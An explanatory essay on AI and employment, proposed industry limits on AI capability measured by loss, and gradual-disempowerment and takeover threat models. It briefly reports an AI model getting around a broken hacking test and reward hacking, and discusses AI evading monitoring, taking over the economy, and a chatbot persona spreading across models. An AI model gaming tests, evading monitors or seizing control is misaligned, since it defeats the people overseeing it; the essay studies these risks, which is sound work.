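Some economists would rather see AI help workers than replace them. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, quoted at length on the blog Conversable Economist, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skill more valuable by extending what workers can do. They argue that a system has to be nearly flawless to replace a person, but can help one despite many more faults. They mention an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations and stocked live fish after customers talked it into it. A stethoscope can't diagnose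 anyone by itself, but doctors do better with one. They describe tools of this kind for teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants.

The argument that AI is too unreliable to work without human checks is true of today's systems, but it gets weaker as AI improves. Suppose an AI drafts invoices and a worker who earns $30 an hour spends six minutes checking each one, which costs $3. If a wrong invoice costs the firm $100, checking is worthwhile as long as more than 3% of the drafts are wrong. When the error rate falls to 1%, skipping the check costs $1 on average and saves $3, so the firm no longer needs the worker. People would keep checking for longer where mistakes are more expensive. If a mistake costs $10,000, as it might in medicine, and a check still costs $3, checking remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.03%.

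Companies may also use AI to replace workers when using it to help them would work better. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson worry that business habits lead companies towards replacement, and point out that the American tax code favours spending on machinery over spending on training. They want governments to correct this, and governments have influenced the adoption of technology before. In 2009, Congress passed a law that used incentives and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

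*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers add to the bias toward replacing people through the tests they use. Most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, so developers build substitutes for people because those score well. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure how well people and AI work together, using cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening, simulated people for quick trials, and real people for systems close to release. They cite research showing that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the team worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. In another study, non-experts produced creative work closer to expert quality when an AI commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when the AI wrote the drafts.

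The evidence on teams of people and AI is mixed. Such teams judged medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either people or AI alone, but adding an AI teammate often damages communication and trust within a group. Kulveit and colleagues admit that testing with real people is slower and more expensive. Their measure also can't make a human partner useful forever, and human partners already make the best chess programs play worse.

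AI designed only to assist people would not fully automate work. Subsidies could slow the replacement of workers while people still contribute something. Once a firm would do better without its workers, someone has to pay to keep them, and it would take a law to make every competitor pay.

### Agreed limits on capability

The leaders of AI companies have begun to discuss such laws for AI itself. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Their plan also included building an automated AI researcher. They expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028, and described commercial and national competition as hard to escape.

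In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people could understand. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. At the first limit, Altman and Brockman would ask whether people can still monitor the models.

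A limit on how far AI may exceed people would still allow a system that did every job as well as a person, and that system could replace every worker. The proposal therefore addresses the threat more than the loss of jobs. It could help keep the peace, as Goldstein hopes, because a steady balance of power gives neither side a reason to strike early. Protecting jobs would require a lower limit, such as a ban on AI that runs companies without people.

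Any limit needs a yardstick, and Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If pₙ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over N pieces

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right)$$

A model that gave the correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning it was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but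 doesn't know what they will be. He suggests that companies agree not to pass a certain loss until they have reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports how he compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability:

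| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have treated GPT-4o and o1 alike, although it was o1 that got around the broken hacking test. Loss doesn't capture the stage of training that Yudkowsky argues makes systems tenacious. Kaplan adds that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting loss alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score rather than do the task as intended.

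Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies because they use different texts. Counting training computation would not obviously work better, because most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also make companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

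That last measure comes closest to limiting automation, because it keeps humans doing part of one job, AI research, for a while. Companies also badly want to automate that job.

Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. OpenAI says that it paused training its most capable models to work on safety, and that it lost ground to competitors without knowing whether they were taking similar care. Anthropic has delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law can make every company comply.

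Companies may not hold back much without one. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite their public calls to slow down. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman says that "pacing" does not mean "stopping".

American law wouldn't bind China's companies, but their progress may depend on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind American companies, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. They would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down, so the United States could probably slow down for a time without losing its lead. A complete halt would be harder for the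 United States to sustain alone, because Chinese companies would keep improving, though more slowly, and could eventually sell the unstaffed warehouses that American companies had agreed not to build.

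## Could people lose control without any AI being hostile?

If AI that did exactly what its owners asked and never harmed anybody replaced the workers in every business, army and ministry, people could still lose control of their future, because the organisations that feed and protect them would no longer need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do and without any AI plotting to seize power. Unlike Katja Grace's argument about unemployment and extinction, which depends on AI agents having the wrong goals, this one requires only that organisations keep choosing whatever works best.

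People keep a society working for them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do it without trying. A café sells coffee at a price its customers can afford, though no law requires it to, because the customers have wages to spend. They have wages because other businesses need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence probably matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

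### What changes when nobody is needed

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so most firms earn their money by giving people what they want. If AI did the work, less income would go to workers and firms would sell more to each other. Suppose a mill makes $1 million a year grinding flour, and a data centre offers $3 million a year for the mill's site and electricity. The owner accepts and the mill stops making flour, although nobody decided that people should go without bread.

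The price of flour would then rise until milling became profitable again, if people could afford to buy it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish a mild outcome from a severe one. In the mild outcome, people grow richer but lose influence, and most economic activity goes into projects that don't benefit them. In the severe outcome, people can no longer afford what they need. Firms outbid them for land and energy, or stop running the supply chains that keep them alive.

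Culture has depended on people too, since customs and beliefs could spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas without people, so a belief could thrive among machines while harming every person who adopted it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, calls this a great point. In a small early example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

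Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they can refuse.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, put this more strongly in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that Western states had treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects unemployed people, with a lot of free time and AI to help them organise, to protest so effectively that governments crack down. Today a government that restricted everyone's movements would also stop them getting to work, but under full automation it would not need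 their work.

Duvenaud also worries that if everyone lives on a basic income from a fixed budget, any group that wins an extra $1,000 takes it from the others, so each group has a reason to want the others silenced. He grants that people might instead persuade the government to enlarge the budget.

If firms stop paying wages, the state could tax the firms and support everyone. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame an economy organised around endless growth more than AI itself, but they think a wealth tax and a basic income would be necessary if AI replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their food, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

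### Countries that live on oil

Suppose a town raises $8 million of its $10 million budget from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon leave the mayor unable to pay anybody. If the whole $10 million came from a robot factory, the mayor could ignore the strike. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the town with the factory to countries that live on oil or minerals, which often do little for their citizens because their governments can get money out of the ground. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect other countries to move towards a similar dependence on taxes from AI companies.

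Oil money doesn't determine how a government behaves, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from their resources, and each had one autocrat in charge for decades. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine discuss one possible explanation, that the Gulf monarchies built welfare states when they feared revolt. They doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

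Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and the research Drago and Laine cite suggests this order matters. Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Today's democracies would therefore do better to decide who will get the income from AI before that income arrives.

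A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions. The commenter also finds it implausible that AI progress would stop exactly where AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous. But Drago and Laine's argument requires AI to be obedient, not weak. That assumption is doubtful, since developers cannot yet guarantee obedience.

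In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson raises a similar worry from labour economics. He argues that workers have bargaining power because much of the knowledge a business needs is in their heads, where nobody else can own it. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can own and copy it. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but the people receiving it could do little if those in control stopped sharing it. He calls this a trap because people without power would have no way to gain any.

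Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists supported it on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but once the winners had gained power, they did not. Like Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, he proposes AI that helps workers instead of replacing them as a remedy.

### Companies without owners

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how people could lose their bargaining power in an automated economy. Idealists first set up companies run entirely by software, perhaps to make finance or logistics more transparent. Similar companies move into mining, oil and forestry and sell raw materials to the rest. If together these companies can maintain and expand themselves without people, humanity loses its "trade leverage", because it no longer has anything they need that it could withhold.

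Critch and Krueger expect the companies' pollution and use of resources to endanger people by default, because people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. To keep people safe, the companies would have to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons other than what people produce. No single person or firm would have built this economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

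Companies could own themselves only if the law allowed it, and a legislature could refuse. The proposal to give AI systems property rights in order to prevent a war has a drawback, because the same rights could allow the growth of a machine economy that has no obligations to people.

### Handing over decisions

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe two ways AI could come to make the main decisions in an economy. People might hand those decisions over for efficiency, under the same competition that would push a warehouse owner to replace the last 12 employees. Or AI systems with goals of their own might take control of them in a conflict over energy and raw materials.

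Growiec and Prettner point out that neither route requires an AI to be conscious or to bear people ill will. But seizing energy that people need is hostile even without ill will, so only the handover could happen without any hostile AI.

They write the chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do every job arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. If they are right at first, p₄ is the chance that nobody can correct them when circumstances change. If each is 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%, with 12.5% from goals that are wrong from the start and 6.25% from goals that nobody can correct later.

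In the calculation's best outcome, AI has also taken over, and it runs the economy for people's benefit. People would still have lost control, because they could no longer interfere with its decisions. The calculation counts this as a complete success because it measures only how long people survive and how much they consume.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner acting for all humanity should accept. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it grows by 30%, but everyone may die at once. The planner measures satisfaction with

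$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

where C is consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival, and θ is the planner's aversion to risk. At θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, satisfaction can never exceed 2, so extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing. With the future discounted at 3% a year, the planner should accept a risk of extinction no higher than 0.28%. At θ = 1 satisfaction has no ceiling, and the acceptable risk is 45%.

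The 0.28% acceptable risk depends heavily on how well off people are at the start. The published results imply a starting level about 47,000 times the bare minimum, which gives people 99.5% of the maximum possible satisfaction. If they started at 50 times the minimum and nothing else changed, the acceptable risk would be about 9%.

The case for spending on safety is more robust. Growiec and Prettner find that at θ = 1 it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Starting at 50 times the minimum lowers this only to about 75%. They add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to take risks.

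### People who already live without working

Many pensioners, children and shareholders live well without working. Governments also support people with severe disabilities who have never been able to work. These groups would be destitute if being needed were all that protected people. Under full automation, everyone might live like a comfortable pensioner, with shares, a vote and the protection of the courts.

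Supporting everyone might not be expensive. If AI multiplied the world's output by 100, giving everyone today's average income would take 1% of it. A country that stopped paying and invested the money instead might grow by 20% a year rather than 19.8%. After 50 years, its economy would be only about 9% larger than if it had kept paying, so competition between countries would be a weak reason to stop supporting people.

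Land is a bigger problem because, in Matthew Barnett's formula, its rent rises as fast as output. Duvenaud imagines his family living contentedly on an acre while others come to see this as selfish, because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings.

Ownership does not protect people who have only their labour. The economist David Friedman points out that they could not go back to making things the old way, because they would have to outbid the machines for the land and materials.

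Owners can also fall behind. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. As far as he knows, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. However, they didn't starve, and someone who owned shares in every company would have a stake in both new and old industries.

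That stake could still shrink. Suppose machines earn a return of 20% a year. People own 99% of them and spend half of what they earn, while companies without owners hold the other 1% and reinvest everything. People's wealth then grows by 10% a year and the companies' by 20%. After about 53 years the companies own half of the machines, although people are more than 150 times as rich as at the start. A law against ownerless companies would prevent this, so the protection ownership offers depends on the law.

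Votes and laws depend on someone carrying them out. Pensioners can't strike, but the nurses, police officers and tax collectors who expect to become pensioners can. Under full automation, AI would do those jobs, so nobody could strike. People who lost everything would also be unable to earn more, as workers who lose their savings can now.

Duvenaud also mentions kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads. But English kings lost their power to opponents with armies. Charles I was executed in 1649 after fighting a civil war against Parliament, and James II fled an invading army in 1688. The example is better evidence that formal rights need force behind them than that they fade away by themselves.

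People who could no longer defend their rights by force would depend on AI that respects those rights anyway. Such AI could protect those rights for a very long time, as long as nobody changed its instructions. Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small share of the income forever. He thinks it plausible that they would keep it but be very vulnerable.

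### Obedient AI in a few hands

If every AI obeyed its owner, it is hard to see how AI could end up in charge. On LessWrong, a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks for a plausible story in which power goes to AI systems whose values no human shares, rather than to shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer this, because an AI may serve an organisation without serving any particular person in it. A company's AI might maximise profit for a million shareholders, none of whom owns enough to tell it to stop. Politicians might approve whatever their AI advisers draft because they can't understand the alternatives. But a majority of shareholders could still vote to change the AI's instructions, and a parliament could still reject the draft. If AI is obedient, it is more likely that most people lose power to a few others than that everyone loses it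 to machines.

Rule by a few people with obedient AI could turn out better or worse for everyone else. The rulers would have families and friends, and supporting the rest of the population might cost them little. Most of them would probably not want billions of people to die. But one cruel or frightened ruler could do enormous harm, because obedient AI would replace the officers who might refuse to shoot and the clerks who might deliberately lose the paperwork. Such a ruler could also choose anyone as a successor, whereas ordinary dictators need one whom others will accept.

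AI police that refused unlawful orders would restore some of this protection. They would also be harder to correct if they misunderstood the law, because they could refuse orders from an honest government too. Their designers would have to decide which orders they should refuse, and a ruler who controlled the designers could have them built to refuse none.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, taxing its income, and giving people AI representatives that bargain for them. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete plan for preventing this loss of control. People could still write protections into law and into the AI systems themselves while human workers are needed.

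Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people hand over some control, and then developers fail to align a more powerful AI or one takes over quickly. By then, other AI systems might be running the factories, the power grid and the police, and people would have very little left to resist with.
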